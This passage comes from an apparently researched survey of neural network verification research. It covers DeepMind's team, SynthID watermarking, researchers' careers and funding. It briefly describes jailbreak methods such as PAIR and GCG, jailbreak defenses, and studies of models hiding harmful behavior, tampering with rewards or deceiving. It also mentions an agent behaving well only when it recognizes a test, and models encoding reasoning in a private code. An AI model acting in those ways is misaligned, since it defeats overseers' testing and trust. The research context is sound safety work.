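| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

These final figures come from a mixed-integer solver using the MIT formulation. Intervals alone gave 8.21% for the second row, so training had made the weak method almost as good as the exact one. The largest network in these tests had 230,000 hidden units. Wong and Kolter's approach still did better on CIFAR-10 for changes of only 2/255.

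The team also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on downscaled photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Its guaranteed error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. This was the first meaningful guarantee on ImageNet. However, the network misclassified 84% of unaltered images, while the same design with ordinary training misclassified 49%.

### Proofs for networks that nobody trained to be verified

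Companies often cannot change how they train a large model just to help a verifier. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, therefore worked on networks that nobody had trained for verification. They described a ReLU with input z and output f by three conditions:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, f(f − z) ≤ 0.

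The first two conditions make both factors of the product at least zero, so the product must equal zero. So f is either 0 or z, as it should be.

The verifier then uses the fact that a square is never negative. For the tent network's first unit, z = x, and

(1 + x − 2f)² ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out, replacing f² with fx, and using x² ≤ 1 gives f ≤ (1 + x)/2, the upper line from the first section. A square can also include many units at once, and so capture dependencies that a separate triangle around each unit would leave out.

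Finding the best combination of squares is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of units, or about 10 petabytes for 10,000 units. Dathathri and colleagues avoided storing the matrix by running the network forward and backward to compute the products they needed, so memory grows in proportion to the number of units. Like β-CROWN, their program can stop early and still give a valid bound.

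On a digit classifier with about 10,000 units and 200,000 parameters, linear programming proved robustness for 0.4% of test images and the new method for 87.8%. Attacks showed that no method could exceed 95.2%. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, the new method raised the share from 5.8% to 39.6%, with a ceiling of 53%. On one of the largest networks, which had about 20,000 units and two million parameters, it proved robustness for 32.8% of images, with a ceiling of 64%. The gap widened further in early tests on even larger networks.

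Some problems took three hours on a GPU. The team's method was a large advance, but β-CROWN overtook it a year later.

The team also collaborated directly with outside researchers. Aditi Raghunathan of Stanford shared first authorship of the paper on the new method, which extended her earlier semidefinite method, with four others. In other papers, Gowal and Stanforth worked with Huan Zhang on training that combines intervals with CROWN, and Dvijotham worked with Zico Kolter.

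DeepMind's researchers also released *jax_verify*, a public library written in JAX that computes bounds on a network's outputs for a given range of inputs. It contains the team's own methods alongside Fast-Lin, CROWN, Ehlers's triangles and the mixed-integer formulation, so users can switch between different laboratories' methods by changing one function name. Its list of methods does not include β-CROWN.

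### When did the papers become rare?

The next table counts conference papers about proving properties of neural networks. It uses the publication lists of Dvijotham, Gowal, Stanforth and Bunel on ML Anthology (*Dvijotham, Krishnamurthy*; *Gowal, Sven*; *Stanforth, Robert*) and dblp. Each paper counts once. The lists miss some conferences and some spellings of Dvijotham's name, so the true numbers may be higher.

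| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 6 |
| 2021 | 3 |
| 2022 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 |

The team's output fell in 2021 and stayed low. A smaller group of Bunel, Dvijotham, Kumar, Stanforth and Alessandro De Palma released a preprint on verified training in 2022. The two conference papers of 2024 also came mainly from this group, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial co-authored one of them.

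The same five people wrote *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024), the latest verification paper on Bunel's list. Compressed sensing means reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, which is possible when most entries are zero. They trained networks to do this and proved them correct for problems of moderate size. The mathematics of the problem determines the right answer, so nobody has to decide what it should be.

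### From robust classifiers to watermarks

Gowal and Kohli announced the SynthID watermark in August 2023 in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*. One neural network adds an invisible pattern to an image, and another detects it. Engineers train the two together so that the pattern stays hidden but survives color changes, filters and file compression. Gowal and Kohli led the project, and Bunel was one of its main contributors.

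The problem resembles local robustness, but Gowal and Kohli based their claims on internal testing. They said the tool was not foolproof against extreme changes. It can report a watermark as "possibly detected", much as an incomplete verifier can return "unknown".

Sumanth Dathathri, first author on the semidefinite paper, led the text version of SynthID with Kohli. A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability. SynthID slightly adjusts these probabilities, and a detector later looks for the resulting pattern. According to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), Huang helped start the project, and Bunel, Gowal and Stanforth gave technical advice. The method works less well on short factual answers, where the model has few alternatives, and on translated or thoroughly rewritten text.

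*SynthID-Image* (2025), whose first two authors are Gowal and Bunel, describes the use of the image system at internet scale. It covers attacks on the watermark and when a detector should give no result. It is the only 2025 paper that rankdblp, another bibliography site, lists for Bunel.

Gowal's last listed verification paper is from 2021. In the next two years he published mostly on making image classifiers robust and testing them, which fell under the team's first two aims. His watermarking work on SynthID continued this research on robustness, in which proofs had already become less important.

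### Where the members went

The table includes the seven members from 2019 and two close colleagues, Bunel and Dathathri. The second column gives each person's latest verification paper or preprint in these bibliographies.

| Person | Last verification paper | Later work | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushmeet Kohli | 2021 | AI for science, SynthID, Google Cloud | 2026 |
| Krishnamurthy Dvijotham | 2024 | Security of AI agents | 2026 |
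| Sven Gowal | 2021 | Image and video watermarks | 2025 |
| Robert Stanforth | 2024 | Privacy of AI assistants | 2025 |
| Po-Sen Huang | 2020 | Text watermarks, privacy | 2025 |
| Jonathan Uesato | 2021 | Tampering with rewards | 2020 |
| Chongli Qin | 2020 | Not established | – |
| Rudy Bunel | 2024 | Image and video watermarks | 2025 |
| Sumanth Dathathri | 2021 | Text watermarks | 2024 |

By June 2019, Kohli was already running DeepMind's science program as well as the robustness team. As of July 2026, his Google Research page lists him as chief scientist of Google Cloud and vice president of research at Google DeepMind. He also leads the company's science and strategic initiatives unit. Its projects include the protein model AlphaFold, SynthID, and AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs of mathematical statements. Team members who moved to SynthID therefore still worked on a project that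 Kohli oversaw.

Stanforth and Huang worked with Kohli on a 2025 paper about assistants that fill in forms without revealing information the recipient should not have. Uesato turned to alignment questions earlier than the others. dblp lists two papers from November 2020 that he wrote with members of the AGI safety team, about agents that interfere with the feedback meant to train them. First-hand records do not establish where Uesato or Qin worked in 2026.

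### Dvijotham's return

Dvijotham left for ServiceNow, a business software company, where he founded the AI security research team. He is the last author of DoomArena (2025), a framework for testing AI agents against changing security threats, according to ServiceNow AI Research's *AI Security*. He later returned to Google DeepMind. By early 2026 he was a senior staff research scientist leading work on secure and trustworthy agents, according to MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*.

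He also mentors at MATS, a program in which newcomers to AI safety do research under experienced supervisors. His projects include fixing agent security benchmarks that contain bugs or unrealistic attacks, and scaling up defenses that give provable guarantees without branch-and-bound. Such defenses might limit how fast a network's output can change, or add random noise to many copies of an input and take a vote among the network's predictions.

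The third project, which he calls the science of specification, is closest to alignment. Dvijotham argues that many researchers measure or improve alignment, but that there has been "far less work on the science of specifying behaviors" for agents to align to. He and his colleagues had pointed out much the same gap in 2019. He wants to adapt formal specifications from robotics and computer systems, and to find out what they cannot express. A student with a background in verification could therefore join this project and keep using formal methods.

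### Has anyone said why?

No member of the team appears to have publicly explained why verification papers became rare. The closest statements describe technical limits, but not as a reason to stop. Dathathri and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their method could not yet handle state-of-the-art models, but they pointed out that small networks also control safety-critical systems. In the abstract for his 2021 Los Alamos National Laboratory talk, *Neural Network Verification*, Dvijotham wrote that making algorithms both precise and scalable remained a challenge. He used the talk to present new progress.

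Kohli was explaining why his team existed when he said in 2019 that DeepMind's researchers always had to ask whether they were working on the most challenging problem and contributing in the best way. The same reasoning might well lead a company to move people to new subjects, but he made the remark two years before the team's output fell.

Explanations based on timing are guesses, and some fit the dates poorly. Kohli took on the science program before the team's two most productive years, so his divided attention does not easily explain the later drop. SynthID launched two years after the drop, although work on it must have started earlier. Bunel published on both verification and watermarking in the same year, so one did not simply replace the other. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, he and his co-authors still recommended developing stronger verification algorithms.

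## Which alumni joined AI safety organizations or took up alignment questions?

Jacob Steinhardt is the clearest case of a university verification researcher who made alignment, in the strict sense, a main subject, but he was working on alignment before he published on verification. Scott Viteri moved from formal methods to alignment but had never published on verifying neural networks. Most of the other exceptions study the safety of language models, which counts as alignment only in the loose sense.

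| Researcher | Verification work | Later subject | Alignment | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Semidefinite certificates, Stanford | Tools for understanding AI systems | Strict | Little, since alignment came first |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Semidefinite certificates, Stanford | Reliability when conditions change | Neither | The aim of a guarantee |
| Eric Wong | Convex relaxation, Carnegie Mellon | Attacks on language models, defenses | Loose, with strict aims | Worst-case thinking, attack skills |
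| Zifan Wang | Certified training, Carnegie Mellon | Attacks on language models | Loose | Attack skills |
| Kai Xiao | MIPVerify, MIT | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scott Viteri | None on neural networks | Readable reasoning in language models | Strict | No proof method |
| Xiaowei Huang | DLV, Oxford | Safety of language models and agents | Loose, with one strict project | The aim of a guarantee |
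| Francisco Eiras | Bounds on derivatives, Oxford | Risks of retraining language models | Loose | Worst-case thinking |
| Zhouxing Shi | α,β-CROWN, UCLA | Verification, language models | Loose | Defense against attacks |

Two people from DeepMind, neither of whom came from one of the field's founding university labs, also took up alignment questions. Jonathan Uesato's 2020 papers on tampering with feedback were alignment research in the strict sense, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham now mentors a project on specifying how agents should behave.

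### Two authors of the same certificates

Steinhardt and Raghunathan both earned their doctorates under Percy Liang at Stanford. Liang's group was not one of the eight founding laboratories, but its certificates appeared at about the same time as Wong and Kolter's, and DeepMind's team later extended them.

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang studied networks with one hidden layer. For a given network and image, their method computes an upper bound on the error any attack can cause. The bound is differentiable, so training can reduce it along with the ordinary error. Later that year, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, the three extended the approach to ReLU networks of any depth. Earlier relaxations gave loose bounds for networks trained without them. The new relaxation gave meaningful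 guarantees for three networks trained without it.

Certificates were a side subject for Steinhardt, whose thesis was *Learning from Untrusted Data*. He had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, which is the field's foundational research roadmap according to LawZero's page on him. He went on to OpenAI and then to UC Berkeley. According to the Hertz Foundation's page on him, his main research goal is to make machine learning systems reliable and aligned with human values. His subjects include reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training objective in a way its designers did not intend.

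In October 2024 he and a colleague launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that trains AI agents to study other AI systems. In their letter *Introducing Transluce*, the founders hoped to make it possible to find cases where features related to deception are active inside a model but do not show in its output. This is an alignment question in the strict sense, because it concerns whether a system's behavior hides something its designers would want to know.

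Transluce has a method for computing a lower bound on how often a model's responses match a description in ordinary language, according to the laboratory's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. If the description is "encourages the user to self-harm" and the bound is 2%, the model shows that behavior at least 2% of the time on the kind of prompt tested. A bound of zero would not prove that the behavior never occurs. Verifiers instead compute upper bounds on failure, as the 2018 certificates did, but these are much harder to obtain for a language model.

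Raghunathan stayed closer to the subject of the two papers. She finished her doctorate in 2021, was a postdoc at Berkeley and then joined Carnegie Mellon, where she studies why models fail when conditions differ from their training data. One cause is that models learn shortcuts, patterns that happen to work on the training examples. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds both researchers, sorts its fellows by problem. Its pages *Jacob Steinhardt* and *Aditi Raghunathan* list him under "Alignment" and her under "Assurance".

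Raghunathan also received a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, and ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan* lists the funder among her group's supporters. A count of alignment researchers by funding would therefore include her, although she describes her research in terms of robustness and guarantees.

### From altered images to altered prompts

Eric Wong, who developed the dual method with Zico Kolter, continued working on verification for several years. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Wong, 2025), he worked at Bosch in 2019 and 2020 on a neural network that estimates fuel injection quantities in truck engines. He verified its worst-case error under conservative assumptions about sensor noise. After a postdoc at MIT, he joined the University of Pennsylvania in 2022 and published another verification method with Kolter and two colleagues that same year.

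Wong's best-known later work is on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to do what it would normally refuse. He and his colleagues developed PAIR, which uses one language model to find such prompts for another, usually in about 20 attempts. According to his CV, PAIR was used in Meta's testing of Llama 3 and in *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic study of models trained to hide harmful behavior. That study is alignment research in the strict sense, although Wong's own work was alignment only in the loose sense.

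He also co-wrote SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks that makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. A jailbreak often depends on exact wording, so small random changes can make it fail. Researchers had already used such votes to certify image classifiers.

Wong's stated aims go further than his papers. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Eric Wong*, he writes that efficiency gives people a strong incentive to reduce human oversight of AI, which could lead to catastrophe. He wants to know which safety problems are solvable against a highly capable AI adversary without relying on flaws in that system. His doctoral work also assumed a capable adversary, but one who could change each pixel by at most ε. Nobody has an equivalent of ε for a system that chooses its own actions, so his worst-case thinking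 applies to such systems more easily than his certificates do.

Zifan Wang took a similar route from another Carnegie Mellon group, where he worked with Matt Fredrikson on networks whose output can change only slowly as the input changes. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score by m, and this margin can fall by at most K for each unit of change in the image. Then no change smaller than m/K can alter the answer. Verification takes only one division per image, but training has to keep K small without making the network inaccurate.

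In *Research Publications*, Wang lists three papers on certified robustness from 2023. One of them, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, points out that companies keep deploying models that are open to attack and that few use certified defenses. Wang and his co-authors still favor certification, so the paper does not show that he had lost faith in it.

That same year, he, Kolter, Fredrikson and three others published GCG, an automatic jailbreak that uses a model's gradients to choose text that makes the model comply. Attacks on image classifiers use gradients to choose pixels in much the same way, so his training in robustness was directly useful.

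Wang later announced that he had joined a safety research team at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. In 2026 he was the adversarial robustness lead on Meta's safety report for its Muse Spark model. *Zifan Wang*, a page in the staff directory The Org, also lists an earlier post at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. His own pages do not confirm this, so it is uncertain whether he joined an AI safety organization. His work closest to alignment in the strict sense is a 2025 paper on whether a weaker model can reliably monitor agents built on a stronger one.

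Andy Zou studied under Steinhardt at Berkeley before starting a doctorate with Kolter and Fredrikson, according to MATS's *Andy Zou*. He was first author of the GCG paper, which describes an attack on chatbots, and also worked with Wang on certifying ImageNet classifiers. He describes his interest simply as AI safety.

### Two posts at OpenAI

Kolter, who led one of the field's founding laboratories, has the most powerful safety position of anyone in this history. OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024, citing his work on AI safety, alignment and the robustness of classifiers (OpenAI, 2024). He now chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to Fortune (2025), the committee had four members in late 2025 and could halt a release.

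The committee's questions are much broader than a verifier's. Kolter told the Associated Press that it was "not just talking about existential concerns" but about the whole range of safety and security issues, including models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction and chatbots that harm their users' mental health. There is no public evidence that the committee asks for proofs about models. Kolter probably brought his reputation from verification and a researcher's sense of when a safety claim has enough evidence.

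As of September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had also named Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, to the committee. Kolter, a leader in verification, now shares responsibility for its decisions with Christiano, a leader in alignment. Their influence comes from governance, which does not make Kolter an alignment researcher in the strict sense.

Kai Xiao's job at OpenAI is harder to classify, because his employer alone does not show that he joined an AI safety organization or took up alignment questions. He co-wrote the MIPVerify paper at MIT and worked with Vincent Tjeng on networks that are easier to verify. He summarized his thesis for his defense in *Probing, improving, and verifying machine learning model robustness*. The last part of the thesis covers formal verification, but most of it is about finding a model's weaknesses by testing, for example by showing an image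 classifier the same object against different backgrounds. Xiao's homepage calls him a member of technical staff at OpenAI but does not describe his work there, and the newest papers it lists are from 2021.

### A change of direction in Barrett's group

Scott Viteri began his doctorate at Stanford in 2019 and worked on formal verification with Clark Barrett. One of his projects let the proof assistant Lean check proofs produced by an SMT solver, so users did not have to trust the solver. In January 2022 he switched to alignment. He gave the most direct reason for changing subject of anyone in the table, writing in his CV that he believed alignment to be "the most morally significant project that I could be working on".

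Viteri won $10,000 in an Alignment Research Center contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer themselves. He was also thinking about "ontology maps", translations between the concepts of two different minds. Open Philanthropy recommended a $153,820 grant to Stanford for alignment research by Viteri and Barrett.

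Their main joint result concerns the reasoning that a language model writes down before it answers. This text may be misleading, because the model can reach its answer in some other way. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, change what the model can see. Normally the answer a depends on both the question q and the written reasoning c. In their design, the information has to pass through the reasoning:

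q → c → a.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24. The model writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. The program then removes the question, and the model has to answer from the written text alone. If the text contained nothing useful, the model would have no basis for an answer. The reasoning also has a maximum length, which limits how much information it can carry.

The design guarantees that the question affects the answer only through the text. A model could still, in principle, learn a private code in which words don't mean what they mean to a human reader. Viteri and colleagues, who published the work at a 2026 machine learning conference, rely on training to discourage this, partly by penalizing the model when its writing drifts too far from the original model's. A verification researcher would recognize the guarantee as a property of the construction, but evidence that the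 words keep their ordinary meaning has to come from experiments.

Viteri was still a doctoral student in June 2026, so he is not yet an alumnus. His case shows that a founding laboratory could support a student who wanted to work on alignment. But he came from the part of Barrett's group that studies logic and proof checking, and bound propagation played no part in his move to alignment.

### What "AI safety" covers at Stanford

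Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, two of the three leaders of the Reluplex project, direct the Stanford Center for AI Safety with Grace Gao, an aerospace engineer. Barrett told the Future of Life Institute that existential risk is one of the center's AI safety concerns. He expects techniques for understanding and explaining complex AI systems to be crucial for reducing that risk.

The center's member list, Stanford's *Our People*, gives a short research description for each of its 49 postdocs, fellows and graduate students. The next table shows how many of these descriptions mention certain subjects.

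| Subject named | People | Share of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 8 | 16% |
| Verification | 4 | 8% |
| Positioning or navigation on the Moon | 4 | 8% |
| Language models | 3 | 6% |
| Alignment | 2 | 4% |
| Cars or automated driving | 2 | 4% |

Only Viteri and Emma Beharry, a master's student, mention alignment, while four people work on lunar navigation. Many of the remaining members study autonomous systems in general, which can include cars and aircraft, so the low figure for driving understates the center's interest in vehicles. For most of the center's researchers, AI safety appears to mean keeping machines that move through the physical world from causing accidents.

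These numbers are rough. The list still describes Haoze Wu as a doctoral student, although he left for Amherst College in 2024, and its descriptions are only a few words long, so they can leave out a second interest. Max Lamparth's entry, for instance, mentions the interpretability and safety of language models but not alignment, even though he co-wrote the paper on written reasoning. Counting him would raise the number to three, but alignment would still be a small part of a center that two founders of neural network verification help to run.

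### Huang's four programs

Xiaowei Huang, a co-author of Oxford's DLV verifier, gives the fullest account of how his research changed. On his University of Liverpool page, he divides his group's work into four stages and says each later stage responded to the limits of the one before.

The first stage was formal verification, which Huang calls the gold standard but which does not scale to the networks that companies use. The second was a search for tighter mathematical bounds on how well a network performs on new data, but these were still loose for large models. The third replaced proofs about every input with statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction, for example, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases, as long as new cases resemble the earlier ones. Huang calls this stage "the practical sweet spot". The fourth extends such methods to language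 models and AI agents.

In one project from the fourth stage, Huang's group is developing ways to estimate how often AI agents fall for jailbreaks or behave deceptively. The project is part of the Alignment Project, a funding program led by the UK AI Security Institute. Such estimates are difficult because serious failures may be rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a tester who samples at random needs about three million runs without a failure.

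Rare-event methods are meant to get an answer from fewer runs. A standard technique divides the path to failure into steps. Suppose an agent takes a first step toward deception in 1 of 100 runs, takes a second in 1 of 100 of those cases, and completes the deception in 1 of 100 of those. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million, but a tester can measure each rate with a few thousand runs.

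Estimating deceptive behavior is alignment research in the strict sense, so Huang has come closer than any other founding-laboratory alumnus to moving from verification to alignment. But the estimate is a probability that covers only the situations the tester samples, whereas DLV was meant to cover every input in a region. An agent that behaved well whenever it recognized a test would make the estimate too low. Huang still wants safety-critical systems to come with a guarantee, but he now accepts a probabilistic one.

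He also still has ties to the older field. His group coordinates RobustifAI, a €9.3 million European project on generative AI that runs from 2025 to 2028. Its 18 partners include Guy Katz's university in Jerusalem, and some of its methods combine logic with machine learning.

### Proofs and language models in one thesis

Francisco Eiras covered both subjects in one doctorate. In the acknowledgments of *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning Models in Vision, Physics, and Language Applications*, Eiras (2024) thanks M. Pawan Kumar, who had worked with Rudy Bunel on Oxford's branch-and-bound papers, for helping him start. Eiras says the lesson he valued most was to begin with an important problem and then look for a method that solves it, rather than the other way around.

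One chapter extends CROWN to networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. For heat spreading along a rod, the temperature u should satisfy

∂u/∂t − ∂²u/∂x² = 0.

A network's answer will have a small error, which engineers usually check at a finite number of points. Eiras and his colleagues bound the network's derivatives, and therefore the error, at every position and time in a region. The specification comes from physics. When the bounds are loose, the program tightens them by splitting the region.

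Another chapter examines how a language model's refusals can weaken when a company retrains it for a particular task, whether or not a user intends this. Eiras tested how often retrained models gave harmful answers, and made such answers less common by adding safety examples written in the same format as the task. He extended CROWN to a new problem in the physics chapter, but he offers no proof here that the model will refuse, because there is no equation for a harmful answer that he could bound.

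Shi also worked on both verifiers and a defense for language models as a doctoral student at UCLA. The defense has a model infer, from its own draft answer, what request could have led to it. If the model refuses the reconstructed request, it refuses the original one too. The reconstruction tends to state the purpose that a jailbreak's wording conceals, but the defense works only if the model recognizes the plainly stated request as harmful.

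## Why did so few take up alignment?

No alumnus of a founding laboratory appears to have explained publicly why they did not take up alignment, as people rarely give reasons for something they never did. But several researchers have said what they think verification is for, and a few have said why they left the field. Their statements deserve more weight than guesses based on career records. The explanation also depends on how many researchers one would have expected to move to alignment.

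### Is the number unusually small?

The first tools of the eight founding laboratories had 21 main authors who did not lead a research group. Only one of them (about 5%), Xiaowei Huang, has a documented project on alignment in the strict sense. Using the loose sense adds at least Eric Wong and Gagandeep Singh, which raises the share to at least 14%.

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, a much wider category than alignment in the strict sense. Nobody knows exactly how many people do AI research, but if there were only 30,000, those 600 would be 2% of the field, and a random group of 21 researchers would have about a 35% chance of including at least one. One in 21 is therefore no fewer than chance would predict, though with such a small group the true rate could be anything from under 1% to about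 24%.

Researchers who work alongside verification specialists are not much more likely to choose alignment. Only 2 of the 49 junior members at the Stanford center that Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer help direct named alignment as a subject. Moving to a company was also normal. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* found that about 71% of new AI PhD graduates from US and Canadian universities went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011.

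Unlike AI researchers in general, however, verification researchers spent years asking how to guarantee that an AI system behaves properly, so one might expect far more than 2% of them to have moved to alignment. The explanations below mostly address why their training did not push them more strongly in that direction.

### No formula for what a user intends

Marta Kwiatkowska, who led the Oxford laboratory, can write local robustness in one line. For a classifier f, an image x and a region η around it, the formula in her slides (Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*) amounts to this:

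there is no y in η with f(y) ≠ f(x).

An engineer chooses the region, and the network supplies f. A similar formula for an assistant that does what its users intend would be

for every request x, Intended(x, f(x)) is true.

Nobody has a definition of "Intended" that a computer could use. One substitute is a second network, a judge g, that scores each answer between 0 and 1. A verifier could then try to prove that g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0.9 for every x in some set, and the competition's new file format allows specifications with several networks. But the proof would only be about the judge's scores. If the judge gives high scores to confident false answers, those answers would satisfy the specification, and training the assistant to score well would push it toward them.

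Taylor Johnson, who leads the Vanderbilt laboratory, names "how to define what an AI system should do" as a practical challenge in an interview, *Let's Talk AI with Taylor T. Johnson* (Johnson and Steffen, 2025). He also describes trust as designers' confidence that a system will do what they intend, which he equates with meeting its specifications. Treating the two as the same works well for a steering controller, but it leaves out most of the alignment problem, which is about cases where a system's specification differs from what its designers intend.

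*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that such gaps are hard to avoid when a system has to solve complex problems in an open-ended setting. It adds that a system may not adopt even a correct specification as its goal. For example, a system rewarded through human feedback might take control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what people want.

Researchers in the field have long supported this explanation. DeepMind's verification team raised the problem in 2019, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham was still raising it in 2026. But many alignment researchers treat the missing definition as the subject of their work. Although the lack of a definition is a good reason not to run a verifier on an assistant, it is a weak reason to avoid the question of what the assistant should do.

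Kwiatkowska's own recent work is one starting point for that question. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and a person can exaggerate their ratings to get the result they want. Suppose three people want a setting at 2, 4 and 9. If the developer uses the average, 5, the third person can report 21 and raise it to 9. If the developer uses the middle value, it stays at 4 however much the third person exaggerates.

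Kwiatkowska presents an algorithm with a similar aim for training on human feedback. It gives people almost no reason to misreport their preferences, and it approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow. The guarantee covers how the system learns what people want, so nobody has to write that down as a formula first. Kwiatkowska, a founder of the field, could therefore work on an alignment question and still prove theorems.

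### The size of the networks

The table shows some of the networks that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition. The last column gives the number of inputs that can effectively vary.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 |
| cGAN | Generating images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Testing a special network design | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
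| ViT | Classifying images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilizing a controlled system | 275 | 6 |

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic describes a language model with a few billion parameters as very small, yet far beyond the reach of verification tools. A model with three billion parameters is about 22 times the size of VGGNet16 and about 40,000 times the size of the largest network in the ViT benchmark. The second comparison is closer because language models are also transformers.

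The number of parameters can be misleading, though. The cGAN benchmark includes networks with transformer parts and has up to 68 million parameters, almost 900 times as many as ViT. But its networks have only five inputs that can vary, so a verifier can also divide the input ranges into small boxes, on which linear bounds fit closely.

For a network with two inputs, halving each range ten times gives 2²⁰ boxes, or about a million, which a GPU can process. Five inputs would give 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, so the verifier has to divide only where necessary. With the 3,072 inputs of a small color image, halving every range once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. Verifiers for such networks therefore split mainly on ReLU units.

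Loose bounds also make deep networks harder to verify. If each layer makes the calculated range 10% wider than it needs to be, the range is about 4.6 times too wide after 16 layers and almost 14,000 times too wide after 100. Real networks don't lose precision so evenly. Developers can train a network to keep its bounds tight, as the DeepMind team did, but that does not help someone who wants to check a language model that a company has already trained.

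Transformers also multiply computed values together, and a product is harder to enclose with straight lines than a ReLU. If a ReLU's input lies between −r and r, the upper line is r/2 too high at zero. If two numbers each lie between −r and r, the best upper limit that linear bounds give for their product is r² when both are zero, although the true product is zero. The two errors are 0.5 and 1 when r = 1, and 5 and 100 when r = 10. Once the ranges inside a transformer become wide, its multiplications widen them much faster.

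A proof about alignment would also have to cover far more inputs than a proof of local robustness. A vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 pieces each. A proof about rewordings of one prompt would apply to almost none of the others.

Leading researchers acknowledge these limits. Kwiatkowska lists scaling, loose bounds and complex designs as open issues. Huan Zhang, in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, called a network with millions of neurons "rather big, considering the hardness of this problem". He said that five years earlier, verifiers could handle only networks of a few hundred neurons.

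That improvement by several orders of magnitude did not lead to a visible move toward alignment, though even the larger networks were still far smaller than language models. Scale kept proofs out of alignment research, but researchers could still enter the field by using other methods. Huang gave scale as a reason for leaving formal verification, and the statistical methods he adopted instead later led him to alignment.

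### Who paid for the work

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded verification groups through its Assured Autonomy program. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the program's main test problems, which involved vehicles in the air, on land and underwater. In one demonstration, a small Boeing test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and found a way around it. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that had to inspect equipment on the seafloor without a map.

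Vanderbilt University's contract began in April 2018. According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, its maximum value later rose from $7.2 million to $9.9 million. The university's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* lists three efforts, only one of which is verification, through reachability and robustness analysis of trained networks. SAIL (2018) announced that Alessio Lomuscio's laboratory at Imperial had also won a grant from the program.

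Philanthropic funders of safety research offered robustness researchers less money. The table compares the Vanderbilt contract with three-year grants from Open Philanthropy.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Vanderbilt University | Up to $9,917,853 | Assurance of systems that learn |
| Open Philanthropy | Aleksander Madry, MIT | $1,430,000 | Adversarial robustness |
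| Open Philanthropy | Ludwig Schmidt, University of Washington | $730,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Adversarial examples |
| Open Philanthropy | Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | Adversarial robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | David Wagner, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness |

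The six grants add up to about $3.5 million, roughly a third of the maximum value of Vanderbilt's contract. Kolter's grant provided $110,000 a year, while the contract could provide nearly $1.6 million a year. Vanderbilt's money supported a large engineering project and Kolter's supported one professor's research, so the amounts are not directly comparable. But a student on a project like Vanderbilt's had years of work to do on vehicles and a deadline for showing that it worked.

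Open Philanthropy made its grants out of concern about advanced AI, but it funded work on altered inputs. Researchers could therefore receive money meant to reduce AI risk without changing their subject. Funding for alignment in the strict sense also existed, and Scott Viteri and Barrett received some at Stanford, so a complete lack of such money can't explain why so few researchers took up alignment.

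The US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) for a program it funded jointly with Open Philanthropy, which contributed $5 million. In June 2024, NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million in total (Cooper 2024).

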